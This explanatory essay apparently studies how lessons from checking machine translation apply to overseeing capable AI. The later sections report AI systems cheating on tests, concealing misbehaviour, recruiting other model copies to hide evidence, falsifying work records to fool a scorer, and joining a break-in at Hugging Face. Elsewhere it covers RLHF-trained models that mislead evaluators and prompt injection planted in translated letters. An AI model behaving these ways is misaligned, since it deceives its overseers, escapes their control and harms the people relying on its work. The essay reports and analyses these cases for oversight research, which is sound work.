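In other cases no expert can judge the whole answer, but several can each judge part of it. A cardiologist, for example, may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) starts from this observation. In its method, an AI system answers multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to a different specialty. For each question, the researchers ask a randomly chosen specialist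 only whether the correct answer lies in that person's field. Usually the specialist says no, which rules out one option.

From these rejections they can estimate how often the system is right. Suppose there are four options and the system is right 70% of the time. When it is wrong, the option the specialist ruled out is equally likely to be any of the three wrong ones, so the system will have chosen it a third of the time. The system therefore picks the rejected option in 10% of all cases and avoids it in 90%. They can also calculate accuracy from the share of cases *q* in which the system avoids the rejected option. With *K* options, accuracy is (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2), which here gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

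Rejections require a larger sample than full answers. Matching the precision of 100 full answers at 70% accuracy with four options would take about 386 rejections, and the number rises steeply with more options and a less accurate system. On one set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries, a small sample of full answers put accuracy at 19%, while rejections alone gave 11% with a standard deviation of 16 points. On a larger set of medical abstracts, full answers gave 70.4% and rejections gave 68.8%. Yin and colleagues got steadier estimates by combining both kinds of answer. They also used the rejections to guide the automatic design of AI agents, which outperformed workflows designed by hand.

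However, no specialists took part in the experiments. The researchers generated the rejections from answers they already knew, so the results confirm the statistics but don't show how reliably a real cardiologist rules out options. The method also requires that the right answer be among the options and that each specialist recognise it when it falls in her field. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit open-ended problems and that it fails once humans can no longer give feedback. Because it combines what different specialists know, it can't help when a system's answer depends on something none of them understands.

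### Which lessons depend on an available expert

This difference matters most for Lesson 3, that people change how they rely on a system after experiencing the consequences of an error. The museum visitors learned that they had picked the wrong picture because the researchers knew which one was right. Overseers without ground truth will learn only from errors that are obvious without it, such as a program crash, and may grow more confident in a system whose errors stay hidden. The lesson should still apply to work that can be reliably checked, for example by formal proof. Otherwise, a study of translation users who receive feedback is weak evidence about overseers who don't.

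Lesson 2, that people rely on output they doubt because they have no other way to proceed, also depends, less obviously, on whether they can ask a bilingual. A translation user who could have asked one and didn't may have been saving time or money, so their choice is weak evidence about someone who has nobody to ask. Experiments that prevent participants from getting help are closer to AI oversight, even though they are less realistic as studies of translation.

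Lesson 1, that readers take fluent text for accurate text, depends on experts only if readers trust fluent translations because past ones turned out well. In that case, experts helped earn that trust by testing and correcting the systems. Overseers might be more suspicious of a system without a good track record, or they might carry over their trust in fluent text from easier tasks where the record was good.

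Lesson 4, that aids for comparison work better than verdicts, probably doesn't depend on having an expert available. If anything, losing the experts should hurt verdicts more, because developers usually train and test automatic quality ratings against human judgements, whereas a user can compare two texts herself. Lesson 5, that people confirm good output better than they catch bad output, doesn't depend on experts either if the cause is that people accept output by default. An overseer can do that just as easily as a translation user, but without ground truth nobody could count the bad output she accepted.

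## Translation errors tend to be local

Translation errors are often separate from one another, which makes them easier to count. A bilingual grader can circle a wrong word, correct it and leave the rest of the page alone. People who call translation errors local usually have something like this in mind, but the word covers three claims. It can mean that an error sits in a single word or sentence (position), that an error in one place doesn't make errors elsewhere more likely (independence), or that the harm goes no further than the sentence containing the error (reach).

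An error confined to one spot in a text can still have large consequences. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, planted single errors in translated manuals for farm machinery, such as an extra zero that turned a service interval of 30 hours into 300. An operator who believes that figure will run the machine ten times as long as it should run between services. A wrong dose in a patient leaflet is the same kind of error.

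Errors in different manuals are not always independent either, because manufacturers copy much of a new manual from older ones. In the two manuals Oksanen used for testing, 69% and 42% of the text units exactly matched text in ten other manuals from the same manufacturer. If the manufacturer also copies the old translations, one mistranslation ends up in every manual that reuses the sentence.

### Counting errors

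Professional annotators often use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) to score translations. A translator compares the translation with the source, marks each stretch of text that contains an error, and labels its category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and its severity. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024) describes a version that assigns 25 penalty points to a stretch that doesn't translate the source at all, 5 to any other major error, 1 to a minor error and 0.1 to a minor punctuation error. A passage with one wrong dose (a major error) and two clumsy phrases (minor errors) would get 7 penalty points. The weights don't account for an error's consequences, so a major error that could kill someone gets the same penalty as one that would only confuse them.

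WMT, an annual machine translation conference, runs the best-known comparison of systems. For most languages, its annotators use a simpler scheme: they mark errors as minor or major, without categories, and then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the average number of errors per passage of about 100 words. The last column below shows the median score among the 19 translations graded in each language, one of which a human wrote.

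| From English into | Minor errors per passage | Major errors per passage | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 0.8 | 0.3 | 86.2 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 0.2 | 79.3 |
| Russian | 1.8 | 0.9 | 70.5 |
| Icelandic | 3.2 | 1.7 | 46.2 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.3 | 0.4 | 29.0 |
| Maasai | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

In the first four rows, translations with more marked errors get lower scores, as one would expect if separate mistakes were what made a translation bad. Egyptian Arabic and Maasai are exceptions, with few marked errors but very low scores. Kocmi and colleagues observe that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, and often Swahili instead of Maasai. An annotator can mark an entire passage as one error, which probably explains the low counts. Scores from different languages aren't strictly comparable, since the annotators and systems differ, but the gap of 50 points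 between Japanese and Egyptian Arabic is hard to explain by those differences.

For widely used languages, a typical passage contains a couple of marked errors, most of them minor. The best systems do better than these averages, which include weak systems, and WMT deliberately picked difficult texts. Under MQM, the best system from Japanese into Chinese lost 4.4 points per passage and the best from English into Korean lost 2.5, both less than the penalty for one major error at the weights above.

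But the counts are rough. A researcher who re-examined the Serbian annotations found non-existent words that nobody had marked and correct passages marked as errors. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators annotated English–Japanese passages from the same test. One group marked 2.8 errors per passage under the usual instructions and 3.5 under clearer ones. Another group, which saw different systems, marked 1.9, or 1.3 to 1.6 when it saw several translations of the same text at once. Seeing three at once sped up the work and brought annotators' scores closer together, and WMT (2026) announced that it would use this method for its 2026 annotations.

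The way annotators work also makes them more likely to find errors that are local in position. To avoid tiring them, WMT cut the texts for MQM to at most 12 source sentences, and it split stories into chunks treated as separate documents. An annotator who sees one chunk can't notice that a character's name changes in the next. Stories also got the highest scores of any kind of text. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this is because WMT hadn't selected the stories for difficulty, and because annotators who look for errors may give high marks to a translation that has no mistakes but loses the author's voice. Some of the evidence that translation errors are local therefore comes from a method that is poor at finding errors that aren't.

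### Errors that spread through a document

An omission leaves nothing in the translation to mark, so someone reading an inbound translation can't notice it if the sentences on either side still make sense together. Software can catch large omissions. When Kocmi and colleagues cut the last quarter of human translations, an automatic quality score fell from 0.55 to 0.45, and to 0.38 when they cut half. A missing "not", however, barely changes a text's length.

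Systems can also fail to do the task they were given. Some systems in the WMT test copied large parts of the English source instead of translating it. Others wrote partly or mostly Hindi when asked for Marathi, which uses the same script. Any Marathi speaker would notice at once, but an English speaker sending the text to a Marathi-speaking neighbour might not.

Inconsistent terms are harder to spot, even for a bilingual. A translated contract might use one word for "tenant" in the clause on rent and another in the clause on repairs. Either word may be acceptable, but using both suggests two different people. Pronouns cause similar trouble when the source language doesn't mark gender, and a doctor can be "he" on one page and "she" on the next. Six specialised test sets at WMT in 2025 showed that leading systems still struggled with technical terms and, in some language pairs, with gender.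 The 2026 conference programme, listed on Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026), includes a paper on terminology subtitled "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them". If that is right, systems can mostly follow a glossary once somebody has worked out which terms belong in it.

Biases are a different problem, because the same mistake recurs in unrelated texts. The *Last Translation Benchmark* includes the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The nurses must be men, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses. Someone who asks a second and a third system may therefore get the first one's mistake again. The example doesn't show how often systems fail together, because contributors look for sentences that most systems get wrong.

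The benchmark's developers warn that an AI judge can miss a translation error for the same reason that another model made it. Their pass-or-fail rules avoid this by telling the judge what to look for, but somebody has to know about a problem before writing a rule for it. Lab staff who ask one copy of a model to review another copy's work run the same risk with errors nobody has identified.

Oksanen trained a small language model to translate the manuals back into English, so that an engineer who reads only English could compare the result with the original. Training raised the model's translation scores, but the trained model hid many planted errors that the untrained one had revealed. It did worst when the translation had weakened "must" to "should" or "may", probably because it had learned what English manuals normally say and wrote that instead. Oksanen also trained a model to compare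 the two texts directly. It caught most of the planted errors, but it was weak on units, and most of its alerts on real Finnish translations were false alarms. The back-translation result comes from a small model and a single manufacturer, but the risk seems general, since any model that has learned what a text should say can correct an error instead of reporting it.

### Twenty sentences again

These exceptions change what the hospital's spot check can find. If *k* of the guide's 200 sentences are bad and the grader reads 20 at random, her chance of meeting at least one bad sentence is

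1 − C(200 − *k*, 20) / C(200, 20)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For a single bad sentence this is 10%, and for ten it is about 66%. It doesn't matter where in the document the ten are, as long as she picks each sentence separately.

In practice she might prefer to read whole paragraphs, since sentences are hard to judge out of context. Suppose the guide has 20 paragraphs of ten sentences each and she reads two of them. She still reads 20 sentences, but her chances can be very different:

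| What is wrong | 20 separate sentences | Two whole paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| One bad sentence | 10% | 10% |
| Ten bad sentences scattered at random | 66% | 66% |
| Ten bad sentences that fill one paragraph | 66% | 10% |
| Two sentences in different paragraphs that are wrong only in combination | 1% | 0.5% |

To catch the contradictory pair, she has to draw both sentences, and she would need to read 142 of the 200 for an even chance of doing so. A term that appears in ten sentences, translated one way in five and another way in the rest, is easier to catch, but a sample of 20 separate sentences will still include both versions only about 17% of the time. She should also draw her sentences from the source, because a sentence that the system left out cannot appear in a sample of the translation.

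Errors that affect whole documents weaken any conclusion about the system. If a fault ruins either every sentence of a document or none, 20 clean sentences from one document amount to a single observation. At 95% confidence, the share of ruined documents could be as high as 95%. To lower that limit to 1%, the hospital would need 299 clean documents, rather than the 299 clean sentences in the earlier calculation.

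Some errors appear only when many sentences are considered together. Suppose a system translates a 200-sentence report on a housing dispute and shortens it to 100 sentences, dropping all 60 that support the tenant. A grader could compare the entire translation with the source and find each sentence accurate. Checking the dropped sentences one by one wouldn't reveal the error either, because any one of them could reasonably have been cut.

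The grader could still detect the slant from a sample of 20 sentences by counting how many support each side, provided that she knew the balance of the original and thought to count. If the system had shortened the report evenly, about 30 of the 100 remaining sentences would support the tenant, and a random sample of 20 would have less than a 0.1% chance of including none of them.

### When later steps build on earlier ones

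A translator that gets 99% of sentences right produces, on average, 99 usable sentences in every hundred. An AI system that gets 99% of the steps in a task right may do much worse. If the task has 100 steps, each step depends on the one before, and any mistake ruins the result, the chance of a correct result is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

That is too pessimistic for a system that detects its own mistakes. If it repairs nine out of ten before they do damage, the chance rises to about 90%. But it can repair only the mistakes it detects. It will fix a program that crashes but may not fix one that runs and gives a wrong number, so the mistakes left at the end will tend to be ones that cause no obvious failure.

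Suppose a laboratory asks an AI system whether a new training method makes models better at mathematics. Early on, the system accidentally copies some of the test questions into the training data. It then trains the models properly, calculates the scores correctly and reports them accurately, but the method looks excellent because the models have already seen those questions. An auditor who checks 20 of the project's 200 steps has a 10% chance of checking the bad one. That is no worse than the grader's chance of finding a single bad sentence, but this one error invalidates the project's result even though the other 199 steps were done correctly.

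*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects real reasoning of this kind. It contains five sets of long worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts either confirmed each solution or noted where it goes wrong. The collection focuses on errors bad enough to make the final answer wrong, so it has many examples of a flaw spreading to the conclusion but can't be used to estimate how often that happens. The solutions also answer single questions and are much shorter than a research project.

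A flaw can also be in the plan, much like the flaw in the slanted report. An AI system might run 20 experiments on a method that does nothing and report only the ones that seemed to work. If each has a 5% chance of a false success, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to work. The write-up would describe every reported experiment accurately, so checking those experiments would not reveal that the failures were left out.

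### Oversight by dividing the work

Several proposals for overseeing capable AI systems divide the work into parts that people can check. In process supervision, people label each step of a model's reasoning as right or wrong, and training rewards good steps as well as good answers. Debate and comprehension audits also divide the work, and neither requires any one person to understand all of it.

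Translation is unusually well suited to this approach because the source is already divided into sentences, and each sentence can be checked against its counterpart. An overseer of a research project has no such text, so someone has to decide what the parts are and what would make each acceptable. A mistake in that decision could let a bad project pass every check.

Defenders of dividing the work have good answers to some of these objections. A false conclusion in a mathematical proof requires at least one invalid step, so checking every step checks the whole proof. For other tasks, overseers can add the missing questions to the list. One person can ask whether the plan would answer the original question, and another can ask what the system tried and didn't report. They also don't need to compare every part with every other part. A 200-sentence document contains 19,900 pairs of sentences,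 but a grader can find inconsistencies in one pass by listing how the translation renders each term. Similarly, searching the training data for test questions would catch the contaminated test.

The overseer also doesn't have to find the flaw alone. Recchia and colleagues say debate rests on the hope that pointing out a flaw in a false claim is often easier than verifying a true one. If a rival AI system can name the bad step, the judge only needs to examine that step.

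There is some evidence for supervising a model's reasoning step by step. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lightman and colleagues in which a model trained this way solved 78% of a set of competition mathematics problems, more than one trained only on final answers. But steps and errors in mathematics are relatively clear, and Recchia and colleagues call it an open question whether the method would work as well in medicine, law or biology.

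Barnes and colleagues raised a harder objection in 2020, the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion, with a flaw that neither side can locate. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but can't say which step fails. If one step in a thousand is bad, a judge who examines a single step will almost certainly find it sound, so dividing the argument into steps makes it look better than it is. Other researchers dispute how common the problem would be and whether better rules for debate could fix it.

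Experiments can also make these methods look better than they are. Most focus on whether the judge correctly accepted or rejected a solution, and much less on whether she found the real flaw. A judge who rejects the contaminated mathematics study because of a badly labelled graph has reached the right verdict by luck. Recchia and colleagues built their collection partly so that researchers could distinguish such verdicts from those based on the real flaw.

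Dividing the work seems reasonable when someone can say in advance how the parts must fit together. Proofs and many translations meet that condition. Open-ended research often doesn't, and then at least one overseer needs to look at the whole.

This matters because most findings about translation users come from single sentences or short messages. The best evidence for Lesson 4, that comparison works better than a verdict, comes from people who judged one sentence at a time with its counterpart in view, so it is weaker support for showing overseers two long plans side by side. The evidence for Lesson 3, that experiencing the consequences of an error changes later reliance, has a similar gap. A museum visitor who picked the wrong picture knew which message had misled her, but an overseer whose project fails after 200 steps may not know which step to distrust and could start checking the wrong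 thing.

Lessons 1 and 2 don't depend on errors being local, since people can trust fluent text or lack an alternative whatever the size of the error. Lesson 5, that people confirm good output better than they catch bad output, could become more important in long tasks. An overseer who approves every step of the contaminated study without reading it is right about 199 steps out of 200 but has still approved a worthless study.

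## Translation systems have no aims of their own

An ordinary translation system that gets a dose wrong has nothing to gain from the mistake. It may make more mistakes in difficult sentences than in easy ones, but it won't deliberately place them in sentences nobody checks. An interpreter at a business negotiation who is secretly paid by the other side would translate the greetings and the price correctly, since anyone can check a number, but subtly distort the clause about who pays for repairs. She might still make fewer mistakes overall than an honest beginner.

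A system has an aim, in the sense used here, if it selects its actions according to whether they bring about some result. This doesn't require consciousness or malice. If a system's aim conflicts with its overseer's, the way she checks its work can affect what it does. Unlike accidental errors, which occur regardless of how the work is checked, purposeful errors occur where the check is weakest.

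### What a random check still shows

Suppose ten sentences in the hospital's 200-sentence guide are bad, and the bilingual grader reads 20. Her chance of finding at least one depends on how she picks them and on how the errors got there:

| How she picks 20 sentences | Ten errors scattered by accident | Ten errors placed to avoid her |
|---|---|---|
| She always reads the first 20 | 66% | 0% |
| She draws them at random, but the system can see the list beforehand | 66% | 0% |
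| She draws them at random after the translation is finished | 66% | 66% |

When translation errors are accidental, the reader can choose what to check by habit just as well as at random. But if the system knows her habits, she has to choose at random after the translation is finished, because the translation can't depend on numbers she hasn't drawn yet. The limits calculated for an honest system then hold whatever the system was trying to do.

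Those limits apply only to the work she sampled from. If the system can recognise a test document, a clean sample of test documents may not be evidence about the guides patients receive. The hospital can avoid this by sampling the guides instead.

The grader also has to recognise a bad sentence when she sees one, and a catch rate measured with planted errors may not show whether she can. Suppose she catches everything except wrong tenses, which make up one in ten accidental errors. If the planted errors have the same mix, her measured catch rate is 90%. But she would catch none of the errors from a system that makes only tense errors, however many sentences she read.

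Even a perfect grader may not prevent harm if one error is enough to cause it. She has a 10% chance of finding a single wrong dose, so a system that put one in every guide would have about an even chance of being caught within seven guides, and a 95% chance within 29. A system that did it only once, in the guide where it mattered most, would have a 90% chance of going undetected. By then, the hospital might be checking less after a long run of guides without errors. The limit on the average error rate would still be correct, but it would not protect the patient from that one wrong dose.

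She can improve her chances by checking the dangerous sentences more often. If ten sentences give doses, she can check all ten and pick ten more at random from the other 190. She will then find any wrong dose, though her chance of checking any other sentence falls from 10% to about 5%. This also helps her catch accidental errors. But she has to know which sentences could do harm, and a system with more medical knowledge than she has might find one she hadn't thought of.

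### Selection can hide errors without any aim

Errors can end up where the checker won't find them even if nothing put them there on purpose. Suppose a system gets 20% of sentences wrong and the grader now reviews every sentence. She catches nine in ten of the errors, and the system retranslates each rejected sentence until she accepts it. Of the accepted sentences, 0.02 / (0.80 + 0.02), or about 2.4%, are wrong, so her review has cut the guide's error rate by a factor of about eight. But if she misses errors because of gaps in her knowledge and not lapses of attention, the remaining errors are all ones she can't recognize, and she could read the whole guide again without finding any.

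Training a system to score well does something similar on a larger scale. It favours correct outputs, but also wrong outputs that score well. Which it favours more depends largely on which kind is easier for the system to produce.

Developers often measure translation quality with automatic metrics, programs that score a translation, usually by comparing it with a human one. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) further trained ordinary translation systems to raise their scores on one metric at a time. Most training runs remained fairly stable, but training an English–German system on a metric called BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15% while its score on BLEU, an older metric that counts matching words and phrases, fell to zero.

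The system, trained on the metric BLEURT, had learned to translate almost anything as a clumsy German hotel review that praised the location and the helpful staff. Two nearly identical versions of the review made up 1,075 of its 3,003 test translations. BLEURT scored the review 0.83 against a correct translation meaning "May the sunshine always be with you," and 0.90 against the single letter "a". A system trained on another metric, BARTScore, produced long strings of "Mallorca!" instead.

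Yan and colleagues trace the hotel reviews to the training data, which contained many of them. That made such sentences easy for the system to produce, and BLEURT, itself trained partly on data from similar sources, happened to score them highly. Nobody was trying to deceive anyone. BLEURT did not penalize the fault, but anyone who reads German would have spotted it immediately, and a sender who reads none might have wondered why the same paragraph kept coming back.

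More recent cases are harder to see. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, examined what happens when developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. In one experiment, a system produced 20 candidate Chinese translations of each English sentence and a metric picked the winner. The metrics then scored the results, along with the system's ordinary output:

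| Score given by | Ordinary output | COMET picked | BLEURT picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 | 87.06 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 | 74.33 |
| chrF (matches short strings of characters) | 43.23 | 39.75 | 38.91 |

Each of the two newer metrics gave its own selection the highest score. By the usual rule of thumb, a gain of more than one COMET point means people would prefer the new system more than 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues think this is probably an overestimate here. They found the same distortion of COMET scores relative to human judgements on a different set of translations with human ratings.

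The selected translations may still have been good. Earlier studies found that people generally prefer translations chosen by good metrics, so selection can both improve the translations and exaggerate the improvement. COMET and chrF still agreed on the direction of change for about 63% of sentences, and most of the distortion came from the rest.

The common precaution of selecting with one metric and evaluating with another works poorly if the two share weaknesses. Selecting with BLEURT also distorted COMET's scores for individual sentences, though less than selecting with COMET itself did. Language-model judges had the same problem. When one of them, Prometheus 2, chose among Chinese–English translations, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06. A second language-model judge also gave slightly higher scores, while COMET and chrF scores fell. An overseer who consulted both judges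 would have thought they confirmed each other.

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction. They use translations from systems that the metric hasn't influenced to learn how its scores normally relate to those of many other metrics. They then estimate what score the metric would have given a translation if it had not helped to choose it. For most language pairs in a 2024 test set, the corrected scores ranked systems and translations more accurately than other leading metrics did. The researchers measured accuracy against people's judgments of the translations, and overseers of superhuman AI would have to do without such judgments.

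### Training on human approval

Human judgement can replace the metric in the same process. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the first model to raise the predicted rating. If people approve some wrong answers, training may lead the first model to produce more of them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could consult the text, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their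 own tests.

For the reading task, the researchers used two different reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they imitated human checking by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. They then compared people's judgements of the models before and after training. Correctness barely changed, but approval did:

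| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained model's output as on the untrained model's. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained model invented more convincing quotations and statistics. It also argued consistently for one answer, whereas the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

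Some of the trained model's wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58% of them but failed the first test its evaluator tried. The trained model's program was worse but looked better because its faults were in cases people don't usually check.

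These figures show how an audit can go out of date. Before training, the evaluators caught about 70% of wrong programs, so if they had approved 20 random programs in a row, an auditor could have put the error rate below about 20%. After training they caught only 52%, so the same 20 approvals would only put the error rate below about 27%. An auditor who kept using the old catch rate would be too confident, even though neither the evaluators nor their instructions had changed.

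The size of the effect is in serious doubt, however. A later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reports major faults in the code for the reading task. The reward models never received the text that the questions were about, so they could reward arguments for being plausible but not for being correct. The model being trained received only the beginning of each text, which lacked the information needed to answer in about 86–88% of cases. It therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and when the critics repeated the training, it learned to answer with the same letter almost every time.

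The critics then reran the experiment with the general reward, a newer model, the full texts and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model didn't learn to raise its reward at the expense of the truth. With the newer model and cut texts, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original effect didn't return, so it seems to depend on more than the missing text. Their rerun covered one of the three settings and involved no human evaluators. They found milder problems in programming, where roughly a third of the task descriptions were cut short and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

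Wen and colleagues told the critics that they limited the information by design, since real evaluators also lack the time to read everything. But their article doesn't mention this and presents the set-up as ordinary training. The critics seem right to doubt how much the experiment shows about standard RLHF. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

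Of these two faults, the reward's inability to depend on the text does less damage to the comparison with superhuman oversight, because it is a fairly good model of an overseer with no ground truth. The other fault is that the model in the experiment lacked the text too, whereas a superhuman system might know the answer. In the corrected run, a model that could find the right answer mostly learned to give it, which suggests that this difference matters. Training on approval is probably most dangerous where the system can't easily find the truth and the overseer can't easily check it.

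Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had identified flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them under certain conditions. On the model trained with RLHF, it did little better than guessing. The same doubts about the set-up apply, but it would be unwise to assume that a detector for deliberate deception also finds errors that training has hidden by accident.

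### When the translator is a language model

General-purpose language models blur the difference further, because their training covers much more than translation. A model trained to be polite might soften a threat in a landlord's letter, and one trained to refuse dangerous requests might refuse to translate a leaflet about overdoses. A tenant would notice the refusal but couldn't notice the softened threat. Neither failure would be random, since both would occur in text where the exact meaning matters most. Training can also make a translation stronger than its input, as when Oksanen's small model restored "must" where its input said only "should".

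A different problem arises when the source text contains instructions. A language model receives both its instructions and the text to be translated as words, and may confuse the two. If the landlord's letter includes a line telling translation software to describe the deadline as a suggestion, the model might follow that line instead of translating it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The resulting error would serve the landlord's aim, even though the model would have no aim of its own.

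Checking a random sample of ordinary letters would reveal little about this risk, because the attack appears only in letters that somebody has tampered with. When her letter is one of these, the tenant is in the same position as the company with the disloyal interpreter, even though her translator has no loyalties. Either could try a second translator, but the other side might have paid the company's second interpreter too, and the same line might work on both of the tenant's translation systems.

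### Aims or artefacts in current AI systems

Recent AI systems have done things that look much more like purposeful evasion than a German hotel review does. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which for METR means exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task ruled out. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. The estimate therefore depended on how to count those attempts:

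| How cheating counts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Even the lowest estimate assumes METR found all the cheating, since any attempt it missed would have counted as an honest success. A translation grader has a similar problem with errors she can't recognise, but an accidental mistranslation doesn't usually help the system pass her test.

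One reading of the cheating is that the model was pursuing a high score and hid how it got it. METR concluded from its own observations and from incidents OpenAI shared that the model tended to conceal misbehaviour. In some incidents it tried to get another copy of itself to hide the evidence. Another reading is that the cheating was a habit left over from training that rewarded passing tests. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, which would make the behaviour look less like a settled aim.

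METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. By the same reasoning, it would worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. With accidental errors, a falling count is good news as long as the grader and the material stay the same. With errors that respond to the check, a falling count may mean that there are fewer errors or that they are better hidden, and the count alone can't distinguish the two. (OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's text before publication, but METR says that it didn't change any conclusions as a result.)

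The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, raises the same question on a larger scale. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, and only secondarily to steal the answers.

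Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The test's builders estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited in the way the task requires. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read the records of their work for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify those records. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the records they examined. All the falsifications they found were small trials, but they couldn't rule out having missed subtler ones.

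Much of this fits the first reading. The agents kept at it for days, divided up the work, tried another route when one failed, and wrote in their reasoning that the task did not allow the attack. They also investigated the check itself, whereas the interpreter who slants the repair clause only takes advantage of what her client happens not to check.

The second reading also has support. The agents were trying to pass one test, and wherever Wijk and colleagues saw them reason about falsifying records, the agents meant to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Agents with impossible tasks had no honest way to pass. Some did help the others at greater risk of failing themselves, which is hard to explain if each was pursuing only its own score. But one researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain it. The investigation didn't cover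 how training had produced the behaviour, so it can't settle the matter.

The investigators also ran into the oversight problem. The records were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although some of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. This was like asking an interpreter's colleague what the interpreter had said. They caught the model making errors and describing the agents' conduct too charitably. They didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have.

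### What the checker should assume

An overseer often doesn't need to know whether a system's errors are hidden because it has an aim or because training removed the visible ones. Either way, she shouldn't expect the remaining errors to be where she usually looks. It helps to sample at random from real work, keep the selection secret until the work is finished, and use a check that played no part in training.

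The readings lead to different predictions when the user changes the check. The BLEURT system could keep producing hotel reviews, but it had no way to find out that someone was now scoring it with BLEU, so its errors would stay the same until somebody retrained it. The agents studied their scorer during a task. A system that can do this may adapt to a new check within hours, so a test that worked last month may not work now. Whether the system can learn how its overseer works, which no ordinary translation system does, matters more than whether we call that an aim.

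The difference therefore matters more for some findings about translation users than for others. If people miss random errors, they will probably also miss errors that training or an aim has made harder for them to notice. Lessons 1 and 5, that readers assume fluent text is accurate and that people are better at confirming good output than at catching bad output, should be at least as true of overseers. The main reservation is that an overseer who knows a system might mislead her may be warier than someone translating a leaflet.

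A finding that something helps people catch errors transfers less well to AI oversight. Lesson 4, that aids for comparison work better than verdicts, comes from studies in which no error had been selected to get past the aid. If developers train a system on the approval of people who use a particular aid, the errors that survive will be the ones the aid doesn't reveal. Such a study would count as evidence about oversight only if it tested the aid on errors chosen to get past it.

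Lesson 3, that people rely on a system differently after experiencing the consequences of an error, could even mislead an overseer. She will see only the errors that the system didn't hide, and those may be small and easy to fix. After dealing with a dozen of them, she might reasonably conclude that she knows how the system fails. Lesson 2, that people rely on output they doubt because they have no other way to proceed, applies equally whether an overseer suspects deception or a mistake.

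## The user often knows the intended meaning

*Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák et al., 2021) describes an English speaker who wanted to say in Czech that they were teaching their son English. The software translated "English" as the Czech word for "Englishman". The speaker changed "English" to "English language" and got a correct translation. To make that kind of repair deliberately, someone who reads no Czech must know what the sentence should mean and have some way to find out what it does mean.

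The sender of an outbound translation nearly always knows the intended meaning, because she wrote the original or can read it, but the reader of an inbound translation usually doesn't. A tenant with a letter from a foreign landlord knows roughly what such letters contain, so she would be suspicious of a translation that cut her rent by 90%. But if the letter gave her three days to reply and the translation gives her thirteen, she has no way to notice. Her expectations can also lead her to mistake a correct translation of an unexpected eviction notice for an error.

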